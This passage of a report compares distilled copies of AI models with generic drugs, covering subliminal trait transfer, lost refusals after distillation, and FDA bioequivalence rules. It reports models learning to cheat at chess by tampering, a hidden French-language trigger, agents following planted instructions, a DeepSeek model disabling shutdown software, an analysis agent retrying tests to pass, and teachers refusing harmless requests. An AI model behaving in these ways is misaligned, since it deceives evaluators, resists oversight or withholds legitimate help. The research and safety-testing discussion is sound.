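On Qwen2.5-7B, average compliance across seven safety benchmarks fell from 4.59% to 1.48%, while the average score on general ability barely changed (68.90 to 69.17). The gains depend on the model, since on Llama-3-8B compliance fell only from 3.75% to 3.54%, and a competing method reached 2.49%. The experiment shows that a developer with access to its student's weights can sometimes restore refusals with very little data. A company that had copied Claude could apply the method to its own student without Anthropic's help. But the experiment can't show that an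 original's safety carries over to a different model, because the teacher is a modified version of the student.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A student can also acquire behaviour that nobody would notice by reading its training data. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect, called subliminal learning, in July 2025, and *Nature* published their study the following year. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic experiment. Researchers instruct the teacher to love owls, have it continue lists of numbers, and discard any reply that contains something else. A student trained on the remaining numbers starts to name the owl as its favourite animal. In the original study, this worked when teacher and student came from the same starting model, but failed between GPT-4.1 and a Qwen model.

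The theoretical explanation also rests on a shared start. According to Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Cloud and colleagues showed that, under suitable conditions, training on the teacher's outputs moves such a student in a direction aligned with the teacher. A simplified version of the argument runs as follows. Both models begin with weights θ, and acquiring the trait shifts the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. On any prompt, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about *J*Δ, where *J* is a matrix that gives the effect on the output of a small change in each weight. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference, its weights shift by η*J*ᵀ*J*Δ, where η is a small positive number. The overlap between the two models' shifts is

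Δ · (η*J*ᵀ*J*Δ) = η‖*J*Δ‖²

which cannot be negative. The student therefore moves towards the teacher's weights or, at worst, makes no progress towards them. Nothing in the argument requires the prompt to concern owls. If the models start from different weights, the gap between their outputs also reflects all their other differences, and the guarantee disappears.

The argument covers only one training step from the shared starting point, but real training takes many. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) notes that the theory does not guarantee that later steps stay aligned with the trait.

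*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) reports that an instruction such as "You love cats" shifts the teacher's internal activity mostly along one direction, and that a student trained on the teacher's numbers develops a closely matching direction. Resetting the student's activity along that direction to its original level removed more than half of the trait-related behaviour. Different models represent the same idea in different directions, which would explain why traits pass so poorly between them.

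Since refusal also depends largely on one direction, a teacher with weakened refusals might pass on the weakness through harmless data. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* tested this by suppressing refusal in two teachers to different degrees. Each teacher answered up to 1,000 harmless prompts, and a fresh copy of the same model trained on the answers. The researchers then sent teachers and students 100 jailbreak-benchmark requests and calculated

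τ = (compliance of student − compliance of control student) / (compliance of weakened teacher − compliance of normal teacher)

where the control student had trained on the normal teacher's answers. A τ of 0 means that none of the weakness transferred, and 1 means that all of it did.

At the strongest setting, the Qwen2.5 teacher complied with 92% of the harmful requests, up from 4%. Its student complied with 60% and the control student with 6%, so τ was (60 − 6) / (92 − 4), or 0.61. With Llama-2, it took a stronger setting to raise the student's compliance. The student complied with only 5% of requests when its teacher complied with 45%, but with 25% when its teacher complied with 94%. τ was between 0.25 and 0.32 at the two strongest settings.

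Those ratios are rough, since they rest on 100 prompts and one automated judge. The researchers also did not try disturbing the teacher in random directions, so some of the effect could come from training on any damaged model's output. And the teachers wrote ordinary answers, which, unlike lists of numbers, can carry visible hints of a changed attitude.

*Beyond Owls* has stronger evidence that unrelated data can carry undesirable behaviour. In one test, a model plays chess against an engine it can beat only by tampering with the game. Dubiński and colleagues steered a teacher until it tried to cheat every time, then trained students on its number sequences. The students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the untrained model and at most 7.3% for students of teachers without that steering. In another test, the teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a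 woman's name. A student trained on its numbers answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with women's names and for none with men's names. A safety test could easily miss such behaviour, because the student behaves normally unless the tester happens to use the trigger.

The students in both tests learned from the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely tokens. A rival who sees only written answers would not have these probabilities. In another experiment, a student partly learned an arbitrary numerical skill from such probabilities, but learned only the answer format from the same teacher's written text. Written answers can pass on some traits, as the owl experiments show, but probably less effectively than the probabilities do.

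### How often hidden transfer happens, and whether filtering stops it

Independent replications confirm subliminal learning but find it uneven. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) found the effect in Qwen and Gemma models but almost none in Ministral. In one Qwen experiment, the share of answers naming Donald Trump as the favourite politician rose from about 0.06% to about 78%. Qwen student models also refused less often to name a favourite politician, so a transferred preference can weaken a refusal that nobody was trying to change.

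Researchers disagree about whether the effect would survive ordinary large-scale training. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it disappeared when they trained all of a student's weights instead of an adapter. It also depended on the system prompt. One student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers when tested with the same system prompt as in training, but in only 13.0% without a system prompt, not far above its original rate of 8.9%.

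Two later studies correct part of this. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026), a student trained on 25,800 number sequences named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time when training updated all its weights, and 87% of the time when it updated only the smallest possible adapter. But the gap narrowed with more data, and penalties that held the student close to its starting weights also strengthened the transfer, so adapters are not the only cause. Tang and colleagues observed transfer in a small model after training all of its weights. A large developer can't assume that training all the weights will prevent transfer, particularly if it trains on millions of the teacher's answers.

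Transfer is also possible without a shared start, but it is usually tiny. Tang and colleagues ran thousands of trials with small models and counted how often a student showed more of the trait than any control student. When teacher and student were the same model, this happened in 97% of trials, with a median increase of 35.3 percentage points. When they had different starting weights and had read their training data in different orders, it happened in 19% of trials, with a median increase of 0.8 points.

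That makes hidden transfer mainly a concern for developers who distil a model into another version of itself. If Moonshot did train Kimi on Claude's answers, Kimi is unlikely to have picked up much from Claude in this way, because the two models almost certainly started from different weights. The same applies to good traits, so there is little reason to expect that Kimi picked up Claude's caution from coding exercises.

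Filtering the data is a poor defence, because the trait doesn't have to appear in the content. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), a preference for dolphins passed to student models through faithful rewordings of other text, even after strict checks on the content. The preference rose by 19.1 percentage points when the text was unrelated to dolphins, and by 18.1 when the text contradicted it. Earlier work had found that paraphrasing destroys the signal, according to *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026). The results may be compatible, because rewording a biased teacher's data can scramble the pattern in it, but a biased model that does the rewording can add a new one.

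Tracing the trait to particular training examples does not reliably work either, according to the full title of *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026). Changing the training method looks more promising. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a method called liminal training reduced the unwanted trait while keeping much of the improvement on the intended task, and did so better than paraphrasing or freezing some of the student's layers. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports a method that detects and prevents the transfer without harming task performance. Its experiments used animal preferences, which are much easier to test for than a tendency to cheat.

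A simpler precaution is to test the teacher. If it behaves badly, a distiller can't confirm by reading its harmless answers that they are safe to train on, just as a powder that looks clean may contain an impurity. But a distiller who sees only a closed model's answers can't test it as thoroughly as the company that made it.

### Do illicit copies lose their safeguards?

Anthropic says illicit copies are unlikely to keep its safeguards. That is plainly right for the filters and monitors that run alongside Claude, and the evidence above supports it for the refusals trained into Claude too. The alleged exchanges mostly concerned harmless tasks, and small student models have lost refusals after training on harmless answers. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, student models became less safe even when they trained on a safer model's responses to dangerous requests.

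Anthropic goes further when it warns of dangerous capabilities spreading "with many protections stripped out entirely". A copy that doesn't inherit Claude's safeguards can still have others, from its starting model or from training its developer adds later. GLM-5.2, for example, whatever its origin, refused most openly malicious hacking requests. SafeSteer needed only 100 harmful prompts to strengthen refusals in some models, so cost alone would not stop a developer that wanted to add them.

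Distillation's effects on safety behaviour, including the loss of refusals, are much the same whether or not the developer had permission to copy. But a company that distils its own model can reuse the original's safety data and test the two models side by side, while an unauthorised copier has to build its own safety training or go without.

The experiments on lost refusals are also far below frontier scale. Their students have at most 14 billion parameters, and most were trained through adapters. The datasets contain thousands or tens of thousands of examples, whereas Anthropic alleges millions of exchanges. It is unclear from the results for the few larger students what greater size would do. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the rate of unsafe answers rose by 0.85 percentage points for Qwen3-14B, 6.84 for Gemma-3-12B and 8.43 for Llama-2-13B. The experiments also tested students straight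 after distillation, whereas a company would normally train a model further before releasing it.

A direct test would be to distil a leading model into a large student using coding and reasoning prompts, then measure the student's refusals before and after further safety training. Leading developers are well placed to run this test because, according to Anthropic, they routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones.

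## How a generic drug is shown to match the original

The distillation experiments measured how much a student's refusals had weakened, but AI developers and regulators have not agreed how much weakening is too much. For generic drugs, FDA has set a limit on how much the copy may differ from the original, and a standard experiment for testing against that limit. FDA revised its advice on both in May 2026. *Bioequivalence Studies With Pharmacokinetic Endpoints for Drugs Submitted Under an ANDA* (2026) explains how to run the study, and *Statistical Approaches to Establishing Bioequivalence* (2026), which replaces guidance from 2001, explains how to analyse it. Companies can propose other methods that satisfy the law.

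### Testing two tablets in the same people

Most studies use a crossover design, in which every volunteer takes both the generic and the reference drug on separate occasions, in random order. The volunteers are usually healthy adults, because illness or other medicines would add variation that makes the two products harder to compare. Most companies enrol 24 to 36 people, according to *Comparing Generic and Innovator Drugs* (Davit, Nwakama and colleagues, 2009), a review by FDA staff. A study needs usable results from at least 12 people.

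The two doses must be far enough apart for the body to clear the first one. FDA recommends a gap of more than five half-lives, where a half-life is the time the body takes to remove half of the drug. After five half-lives, about 3% remains. If a volunteer starts a dosing period with more than 5% of that period's peak level already in the blood, the company must exclude that person's result. *Common Bioequivalence Study Design Deficiencies and How to Avoid Them* (Zhang, 2026), a presentation by an FDA reviewer, describes a study that failed because the gap was too short and the company had to exclude many volunteers.

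The clinic keeps conditions on the two days as similar as it can. Volunteers fast overnight, swallow the tablet with a glass of water and eat nothing for another four hours. If food changes how a product releases its drug, the company runs a second study after a heavy, high-fat breakfast. The company normally tests a single dose of the highest strength it plans to sell, because differences between tablets are easier to detect after a single dose than after repeated doses.

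Staff take 12 to 18 blood samples from each person per dose, starting just before the dose and continuing for at least three of the drug's half-lives. The study's endpoints are two numbers from the curve of the drug's concentration over time. The area under the curve, or AUC, measures the person's total exposure to the drug. The highest point, or Cmax, is a rough guide to how fast the drug entered the blood, though it also depends on how much entered and when staff took the samples. In one study Zhang describes, many volunteers had their highest reading in the first sample after the dose, taken at half an hour, so their true peaks may have come earlier.

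### From blood levels to a ratio

People differ a great deal in how they handle the same tablet, and the analysis has to remove these differences. For many drugs, total exposure follows a simple formula:

AUC = *F* × *D* / (*V* × *k*)

Here *D* is the dose and *F* is the fraction that reaches the blood. *V* is the volume the drug appears to spread through in the body, and *k* is the rate at which the body removes it. The tablet affects *F*, while *V* and *k* depend on the person. If one volunteer takes the same dose of both products, and *V* and *k* stay the same, the ratio of the two AUCs equals the ratio of the two values of *F*. This is the main advantage of giving both products to the same people.

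Statisticians carry out the division by taking logarithms and subtracting:

ln AUC(generic) − ln AUC(reference) = ln *F*(generic) − ln *F*(reference)

They average these differences over all the volunteers and convert the result back into a ratio, called the geometric mean ratio. Suppose one volunteer has an AUC of 90 with the generic and 100 with the reference, and another has 220 and 200. Their ratios are 0.90 and 1.10, and the geometric mean is about 0.995. The second volunteer's much higher exposure has no extra influence. Logarithms also reduce the effect of the few very high values that blood measurements tend to include, which would distort an ordinary average.

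### The 80 to 125% rule

The observed ratio is an estimate, since another group of volunteers would give a slightly different one. The FDA therefore looks at the ratio's 90% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that would capture the true ratio in 90% of repeated studies. The generic passes only if the whole interval lies between 80.00% and 125.00% for both AUC and Cmax.

These limits are symmetric as ratios, because 0.80 is 1 divided by 1.25. If a generic delivers 80% of the reference's exposure, the reference delivers 125% of the generic's. On the log scale the limits are −0.223 and +0.223, so the rule treats a switch from brand to generic the same as a switch back. The 20% is a clinical judgement. According to Davit and colleagues, FDA's medical experts decided that, for most drugs, a 20% difference in blood concentration would not matter to patients.

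In a standard crossover study with *n* volunteers, half in each order, the interval runs from

ratio ÷ exp(*t* × *s* × √(2/*n*)) to ratio × exp(*t* × *s* × √(2/*n*))

where *s* measures how much one person's result varies from one dose to the next, on the log scale, and *t* is a number from a standard statistical table. Take 24 volunteers and a within-person variation of 20%. Then *s* is 0.198 and *t* is 1.717, which makes the exponential about 1.103. An observed ratio of 0.95 gives an interval of 86.1% to 104.8%, and the generic passes. An observed ratio of 0.88 gives 79.8% to 97.1%, and it fails narrowly. The table adds two variations on this example.

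| Volunteers | Within-person variation | Observed ratio | 90% interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 20% | 0.95 | 86.1–104.8% | Pass |
| 24 | 20% | 0.88 | 79.8–97.1% | Fail |
| 48 | 20% | 0.88 | 82.2–94.2% | Pass |
| 24 | 40% | 0.95 | 78.5–115.0% | Fail |

The third study passes even though its interval excludes 100%, because it shows that the difference between the products, while real, is small enough to accept. The fourth study has the same observed ratio as the first but fails because its measurements are too noisy to rule out a large difference.

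In the 24-volunteer example, the generic passes only if the observed ratio falls between about 88% and 113%, a narrower range than the 20% difference people often say FDA allows. A product whose true exposure was 20% too low would have less than a 5% chance of approval. A product with a true difference of, say, 15% could pass in a large enough study, but the rule makes such an approval expensive and unlikely.

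Using the 90% interval is equivalent to running two tests, each with a 5% risk of error. One checks whether the generic's exposure is too low, and the other checks whether it is too high. FDA's *Statistical Approaches to Establishing Bioequivalence* (2022), the draft of the current statistical guidance, traces this procedure to advice from 1992. In the early years of the generics programme, FDA tested whether the two averages differed significantly and approved the copy if they did not. Davit and colleagues explain that a precise study could reject a nearly identical product because it detected a trivial difference, while a noisy study could pass a poor copy because it detected no difference. Companies therefore had little reason to measure carefully, but the current rule rewards them for doing so. Anyone comparing a copied model's refusals with the original's will also have to choose between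 testing for a significant difference and testing whether the difference is small enough.

### Fixing the plan before seeing the results

A company that can change its analysis after seeing the data can often find a version that passes. Zhang lists several attempts that FDA rejected. Some companies failed, enrolled more volunteers and analysed the data again. Others failed with the statistical model in their protocol, then adjusted for the volunteers' characteristics until the result passed. FDA accepts a study that adds volunteers partway through only if the company planned this in advance and adjusted the statistics for the extra chance of passing by luck.

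That extra chance can be easy to create. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (Sun, Zeng and Wang, 2026) examined AI agents that analyse bioequivalence studies. In one example, an agent had two valid tests, each with an error rate near 5%, and tried the second whenever the first failed. This raised its rate of wrongly declaring two products equivalent to 5.87%. The increase from a single retry is small, but an analyst with many options could raise the rate much more.

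FDA also restricts what a company can leave out. The company must keep an unusual result in its analysis unless records made at the time show that something went wrong, such as a volunteer not swallowing the tablet. The result could come from a defective tablet, or from a type of patient for whom the two products really do differ. Companies must also submit every bioequivalence study they ran on the same formulation, including those that failed. These rules limit selective reporting, but inspectors are needed to detect invented data.

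### How close approved generics are

Davit and colleagues reviewed 2,070 studies behind generic tablets and capsules that FDA approved from 1996 to 2007. On average, the generic and the original differed by 3.56% in AUC and 4.35% in Cmax. The generics' values were as likely to be higher as lower, so the average ratio was 1.00 for both measures. AUC differed by less than 10% in nearly 98% of studies, and the most extreme ratios were 0.86 and 1.16.

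Chance probably accounts for part of even this small gap. If a company compared two identical tablets in the 24-volunteer study above, the observed ratio would differ from 100% by about 4.6% on average. The review's figures are similar, so the true differences could be smaller still. Most of the drugs in the 49 studies where AUC differed by more than 10% have levels that vary widely within the same person, which makes chance differences larger.

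The review includes only studies that passed, which is a serious limitation. Companies did not have to submit failed studies until July 2009, so nobody can tell from these data how many attempts each success took. Most volunteers were also healthy and under 60. The figures are for blood levels, so using them to claim that patients do equally well assumes that equal blood levels produce equal effects.

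Direct evidence from patients mostly supports that claim. Davit and colleagues cite an analysis of 47 studies of heart and circulation drugs, which found generics and originals similar in nearly all clinical outcomes. The results for warfarin, a blood thinner that needs careful dosing, are less uniform. An American health plan switched 182 patients to a generic and found no significant change in their blood clotting or in the number of dose adjustments. In Israel, a review of 975 patients' records found that some needed higher doses after switching. Neurologists and transplant doctors have also worried about epilepsy drugs and drugs that prevent organ rejection, where a small change in dose could cause a seizure or the loss of a kidney. The FDA considers generics in these groups interchangeable with the originals too, since missed doses and other medicines can shift blood levels more than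 a change of manufacturer does.

### Tighter, wider and different tests

The usual limits of 80 to 125% are too wide for drugs with a narrow therapeutic index, where a small change in dose or blood level could cause treatment to fail or do serious harm. The less the original drug varies within a person, the tighter the FDA makes the limits. With the constants the FDA normally uses, a drug that varies by 10% within a person gets limits of 90.0% to 111.1%. The generic must also pass the ordinary test.

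Volunteers in these studies take each product twice, so the company can compare consistency as well as averages. The draft statistical guidance requires evidence that the generic's variation from dose to dose is less than 2.5 times the original's. A generic with the right average could therefore fail because its levels vary too much.

Highly variable drugs have the opposite problem. These are drugs whose AUC or Cmax varies by 30% or more when the same person takes the same product again. At 40% variation, a 24-volunteer crossover study would pass only if the observed ratio fell within about 3% of perfect equality, so even an exact copy would usually fail. FDA allows companies to widen the limits in proportion to the original's own variability. On the log scale, the allowed difference becomes

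(ln 1.25 / 0.25) × *s*

where *s* is again the within-person variation, now measured for the original alone. For a drug with 40% variation, *s* is 0.385 and the limits become about 71% to 141%. The observed ratio itself must still lie between 80% and 125%. FDA recommends at least 24 volunteers for these drugs, who take the original at least twice so that the company can measure its variability.

The reasoning is that patients on the original already experience these swings, and that such drugs have proved safe and effective despite them. Language models also vary when they answer the same prompt repeatedly, so a checker needs to know how much the original's answers vary before judging how much the copy differs from it. But variation in a model's refusals would justify wider limits only if the original's occasional harmful answers were acceptable.

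Zhang reports that only about half of the generic applications FDA received over the past 12 years included a blood-level study. Some of the rest need no human study. A simple oral solution, for example, can skip one if it has the same ingredient at the same concentration as the original and contains nothing that affects absorption. Blood levels are a poor guide for the inhalers and skin creams discussed earlier, so companies may have to measure the drug's effect on the body, run a trial in patients or combine several laboratory tests.

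FDA's regulations rank trials in patients below blood-level studies for accuracy, sensitivity and reproducibility. Patients recover at different rates for many reasons, which can hide a difference between two products. FDA therefore generally recommends a third group of patients who receive a placebo. Both products must do significantly better than the placebo, which shows that the trial could have detected a product that did not work. AdvBench lacked this sensitivity in the distillation experiments, because student models still scored well on it after their refusals had weakened.

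Abuse-deterrent opioids may be the closest thing in medicine to a model with safeguards. They are painkillers in tablets designed to be hard to crush, inject or snort. The maker of a generic version must show that it deters abuse at least as well as the original. This is a one-sided, or non-inferiority, test, because it is acceptable for the generic to be harder to abuse. The draft statistical guidance describes a sequence of tests under increasingly difficult conditions, and the generic must pass each one before the company moves to the next. A tester could use a similar sequence on a copied model, starting with plain harmful requests and moving on to more determined attacks.

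### When a match under one condition fails under another

A bioequivalence study applies only to the conditions tested. Davit and colleagues describe a generic oral solution of cyclosporine, a drug that prevents organ rejection. It matched the original when volunteers took it in water but not in apple juice. FDA changed its regulations as a result. It now advises that if a label requires patients to take a drug in one of several drinks, the company should test one and provide evidence that the others would make no difference.

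The antidepressant bupropion is a more serious case, because patients discovered the problem. The brand-name product, Wellbutrin XL, releases the drug slowly and comes in 150 mg and 300 mg tablets. FDA's *Bupropion Hydrochloride Extended-Release 300 mg Bioequivalence Studies* (2013) explains that the agency approved five generic versions of the 300 mg tablet without requiring any company to test that strength in people. The companies tested their 150 mg tablets, and FDA assumed the result would also hold at 300 mg. In a letter quoted by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, FDA said it had avoided the higher dose because it was concerned about the risk of seizures.

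One of the five was Budeprion XL, which Impax made and Teva sold. FDA approved it in December 2006 and soon began receiving reports that patients who switched from the brand to a generic were getting less benefit. The complaints appeared to be linked to Budeprion, so FDA asked the companies to test the 300 mg tablet in people who had reported problems. The companies started a study but abandoned it in late 2011, saying they could not recruit enough of these patients.

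By then FDA had decided to fund its own study, which compared the two 300 mg tablets in 24 healthy volunteers. The results, which arrived in August 2012, showed that Budeprion did not release bupropion into the blood at the same rate or to the same extent as Wellbutrin. In September FDA asked Impax to withdraw the tablet, and the companies stopped shipping it. FDA's *Impax Laboratories, Inc.; Withdrawal of Approval of Bupropion Hydrochloride Extended-Release Tablets* (2013) formally ended the approval in March 2013, more than six years after it was granted. Citeline's *Generic Bupropion XL Must Be Retested* says this was apparently the first time patients' complaints had led FDA to downgrade a generic's equivalence rating.

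When FDA announced the result in October 2012, it said the problem might be unique to Budeprion, but it asked the other four manufacturers to test their 300 mg tablets. Three products passed, but Watson's failed, and the company agreed to withdraw it in 2013. So two of the five generics that FDA had approved by extrapolation did not match the original at the higher dose. The 150 mg version of Budeprion stayed on the market.

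FDA did not know exactly why the 300 mg tablet had failed. One hypothesis, which RAPS quotes from the agency's plans for further research, was that the products released the drug in different patterns, so the gut eliminated it differently. Whatever the cause, a match at one dose did not guarantee a match at twice that dose, and an experiment on only 24 people would have shown this before approval.

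FDA stopped accepting the shortcut for 300 mg bupropion, but it still lets companies extrapolate between strengths of many ordinary tablets. One strength has to pass testing in people, every strength has to dissolve acceptably in the laboratory, and the ingredients have to be in similar proportions across strengths. AI developers could skip tests in similar ways. A company might distil a model in three sizes and test the safety of only one, or test single questions and assume that the results hold for an agent working through a long task. These extrapolations may be sound, but the company would need evidence for each, because no formula relates a small model's refusals to a large one's.

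### Medicines made by living cells

The standard generic study assumes that both products contain the same molecule. Chemists can confirm this for a small molecule such as bupropion. Biologics, such as insulin and the antibodies used to treat cancer and arthritis, are much larger molecules made by living cells. Depending on the cell line, the nutrients and the temperature, the cells may attach sugars to a protein in slightly different patterns or fold some of it incorrectly. Two factories that start with the same gene can end up with different mixtures, and even batches from one factory vary.

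In 2010 the US Congress created a separate approval route for biosimilars, which are copies of biologics. A biosimilar must be "highly similar" to the original rather than identical because, as UConn School of Pharmacy explains, nobody can replicate a biologic perfectly. The maker must also show that there are no clinically meaningful differences in safety, purity or potency. The maker first compares the two products' structure and function in detail in the laboratory, then compares their levels in the blood and checks whether patients' immune systems react to the copy.

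For years FDA usually expected a further trial to compare how well the two products worked in patients. In draft guidance of October 2025, it proposed dropping this trial in many cases, reasoning that modern laboratory methods are more sensitive than a trial to differences between two proteins. To skip the trial, the maker would have to be able to purify and characterise both products well, and scientists would have to understand how the measured properties affect the drug's performance. A blood-level study would also have to be feasible and clinically relevant. FDA might still ask for an efficacy trial where these conditions do not hold, as with some drugs injected into the eye.

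A copied model can resemble any of these products, depending on how its developer made it. A host that runs the original weights is using the same active ingredient, and anyone with access to both files can check that they match exactly, which isn't possible with two tablets. Quantization is more like a new formulation of that ingredient, which can alter the effect, so it needs a test. An independently rebuilt model is more like a new drug for the same disease. Its developer can learn from the original's trials but can't use them as evidence that the new product is safe.

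A distilled model most resembles a biosimilar, since the way it is made shapes the result, which the developer cannot fully specify in advance. But it can differ more from its original than a biosimilar, which normally has the same amino acid sequence as the original drug. A student model may have a different design and a fraction of the teacher's parameters. There is no reason to expect its weights to match the teacher's, and nobody can yet determine its behaviour from its weights.

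FDA's case for dropping efficacy trials therefore does not apply to distilled models. That case depends on laboratory measurements that are more sensitive than a trial and that scientists can relate to the drug's effects in patients. The refusal direction, the nearest candidate for such a measurement, did not reveal the weakened refusals in the LLaMA student described earlier. Until researchers have better measurements, checkers have to test a distilled model's behaviour directly.

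## Choosing what to compare the copy with, and on which behaviours

A generic-drug company knows before it starts that it will compare its product with the approved original, usually on AUC and Cmax. Someone testing a copied model has to choose both the reference and the behaviours, and different reasonable choices can lead to opposite conclusions about the same copy. The tester should therefore make both choices before seeing any results, as FDA expects drug companies to plan their analysis in advance.

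### The teacher, the starting model or a fixed standard

The obvious model to compare the copy with is the original (its teacher), because a buyer who switches to the copy wants to know what protection they would lose. Comparing the copy with its own starting model shows whether distillation did any damage, which a developer needs to know when deciding whether to change the training. In Jahan and Sun's medical experiment, the copy's rate of unsafe answers was 20 percentage points higher than the original's and 40 points higher than its starting model's.

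Comparing the copy with a fixed standard requires no second model. *Toward a safer future* (2026), by Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, introduced one such standard, the Safety Index, on 1 December. The index combines five sets of tests. The score for each set balances the share of harmful requests a model refuses against the share of harmless ones it answers, with more weight on the refusals. The index covers harms that almost everyone condemns, such as help with biological weapons. It leaves out bias, manipulation and privacy, where the right response depends more on judgement or context.

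A buyer can use such a score without knowing whether a model is a copy, but someone still has to decide what score is good enough. Models with the same score can also behave very differently. If refusing harmful requests counts twice as much as answering harmless ones, a model that refuses 90% of harmful requests and answers 60% of harmless ones scores 80, the same as a model that refuses 75% and answers 90%.

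### When matching the original is the wrong goal

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that R1-0528, the most secure of three DeepSeek models tested in 2025, answered 94% of openly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on R1-0528 were also 12 times more likely, on average, than agents built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their material. A student model that reproduced both results would pass a test of equivalence to R1-0528 and still be unsafe.

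Comparing a copy with an unrelated model can reveal a weakness but not its cause. In *Safety for Whom?* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from R1 complied with 58% of harmful requests on average, while Qwen3-8B complied with 26%. Qwen3-8B is neither the distilled model's teacher nor its starting model, so the gap does not show what distillation changed.

A teacher can also be too cautious. *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* (2026) describes a Gemma student that refused 10% of harmless requests when its teacher refused 32%, so matching the teacher would have made it less useful. With a different prompt template, the student refused 19.5% and the teacher 12%, so a tester who tried only one template could have drawn the wrong conclusion about which model was more cautious. In the SafeSteer experiment, Li and colleagues used a teacher that refused nearly all of 805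 harmless instructions. Their student learned to refuse harmful requests without picking up this habit.

A less capable copy may also need less protection, because its refusal rate on weapons questions matters less if it cannot give useful help with a weapon. In August 2025 OpenAI retrained its open-weight model gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, to see how dangerous it could become if misused. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* reports that even this version performed below o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already placed below its "High" risk level for biology.

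But a copy that is less capable than the original can still be dangerous. In tests by UK AISI and CAISI, Kimi K3 did not achieve the most serious type of software exploit in any of 41 tasks, while the leading models did so in an average of 20. Yet in one of ten attempts, K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The network had no active defenders, so this does not show that K3 could break into a well-protected company. Some harms also require little ability. A small model can reveal a patient's records as easily as a large one, so a copy should not get a more lenient privacy test because it is worse at mathematics.

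### Which version, and with which safeguards

To check what distillation preserved, a tester needs to compare the student with the version of the original model that produced its training data, because a developer may change safety training between versions. *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that a Chinese AI-safety group found stronger safety controls in DeepSeek's latest model than in earlier versions, although the latest model could still disable software meant to shut it down. If a company had distilled an earlier version and a tester compared the student with the latest one, the difference would include DeepSeek's own improvements as well as any damage from copying. A buyer choosing between products, however, needs a comparison with the version now on sale.

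Open-weight originals are easier to use as references because, as UK AISI points out, the provider cannot change or withdraw them once people have downloaded them. With a closed model, the tester depends on the provider to keep the old version running.

The tester also has to decide whether to include the filters around each model. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026), a small independent study, tested K3 both through Moonshot's own service and on another company's servers. Through Moonshot, K3 appeared to refuse 70% of harmless requests and 98% of harmful ones. On the other servers, the rates were 4.0% and 86.5%. Agarwal attributes most of the refusals of harmless requests to Moonshot's filter, which returned empty replies. A tester who used the Moonshot figures to measure the effect of K3's training would have greatly overestimated how cautious the model itself is.

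The two set-ups also differed in whether K3 could reason before answering. On a test of honesty under pressure, K3 scored 0.94 through Moonshot and 0.508 elsewhere, and the filter, the reasoning or both could have contributed to the gap. To find out which mattered, a tester has to change one setting at a time.

### When the original is no longer available

Generic-drug companies sometimes cannot obtain the reference product. *Using AI to Address Practical Challenges for Generic Drugs* (Langevin, 2026), presented at an FDA workshop in June 2026, lists several substitutes: using another strength or formulation of the drug, drawing on the original maker's old studies, or simulating the missing results.

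Langevin, a pharmacy researcher, proposed a version of the last option. An AI system first extracts published facts about the drug, including its typical AUC and Cmax and how much they vary between people. A statistical model then generates simulated patients taking the original, and the company compares its generic with those who best match its own volunteers. Each simulated patient is graded on how well real data support it, and flagged if it has too much influence on the result. The method depends on assumptions about the original that nobody can check directly. If they are wrong, the results could be biased, or bad generics could pass too often. Langevin's presentation was a research proposal, not FDA policy.

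AI developers also retire models, and keep some strong models for internal use. Saved answers from the original are the nearest equivalent to a drug maker's old studies, but they are useful only if the tester can run the copy on the same prompts with the same settings. A later version of the original is like another strength of the drug, and using it as the reference requires evidence that its safety behaviour stayed the same. A simulated reference is least convincing for AI, because the obvious way to simulate a retired model is to train another model to imitate it, which would produce another copy of unknown quality. It would be much better for developers to run a standard set of safety tests before retiring a model and keep the full answers. If the original was never public, only its developer can do this.

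### Choosing the behaviours

Each kind of safety behaviour needs its own measurement, and most also need a second one to catch models that score well for the wrong reason.

| Behaviour | What to count | How a bad model could still score well |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing direct harmful requests | Harmful questions answered in chat | It refuses almost everything |
| Refusing the same requests as an agent | Harmful actions taken with tools | It is too poor at using tools to act |
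| Resisting hijacking | Planted instructions followed | It ignores the documents altogether |
| Protecting privacy | Personal details revealed | It fails to find the details |
| Honesty | False statements made under pressure | It declines to answer |
| Answering harmless requests | Harmless requests refused | It answers everything, including harmful requests |

The gap between chat and agent tasks has the best evidence. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) used matching requests in finance, healthcare, education and law. In one version the model could only talk, and in the others it had tools, such as one that retrieves patient records. A program checked the tool calls for forbidden actions. For each of five models, between 10% and 52% of the harmful requests it refused in chat led to an unsafe tool call under ordinary prompting. *Mind the GAP* (2026) reports this kind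 of gap in every leading model it tested.

Command R 7B had the smallest gap but was not especially safe. It called a tool for only 11% of harmful requests, but all of those calls were unsafe. It also used tools for just 40% of harmless requests, compared with 83% for Llama-3.1-70B. A distilled model that had lost some of its teacher's skill with tools could also look safer because it used them less, so a tester should report how many harmless tasks the model completes as well as how many harmful ones.

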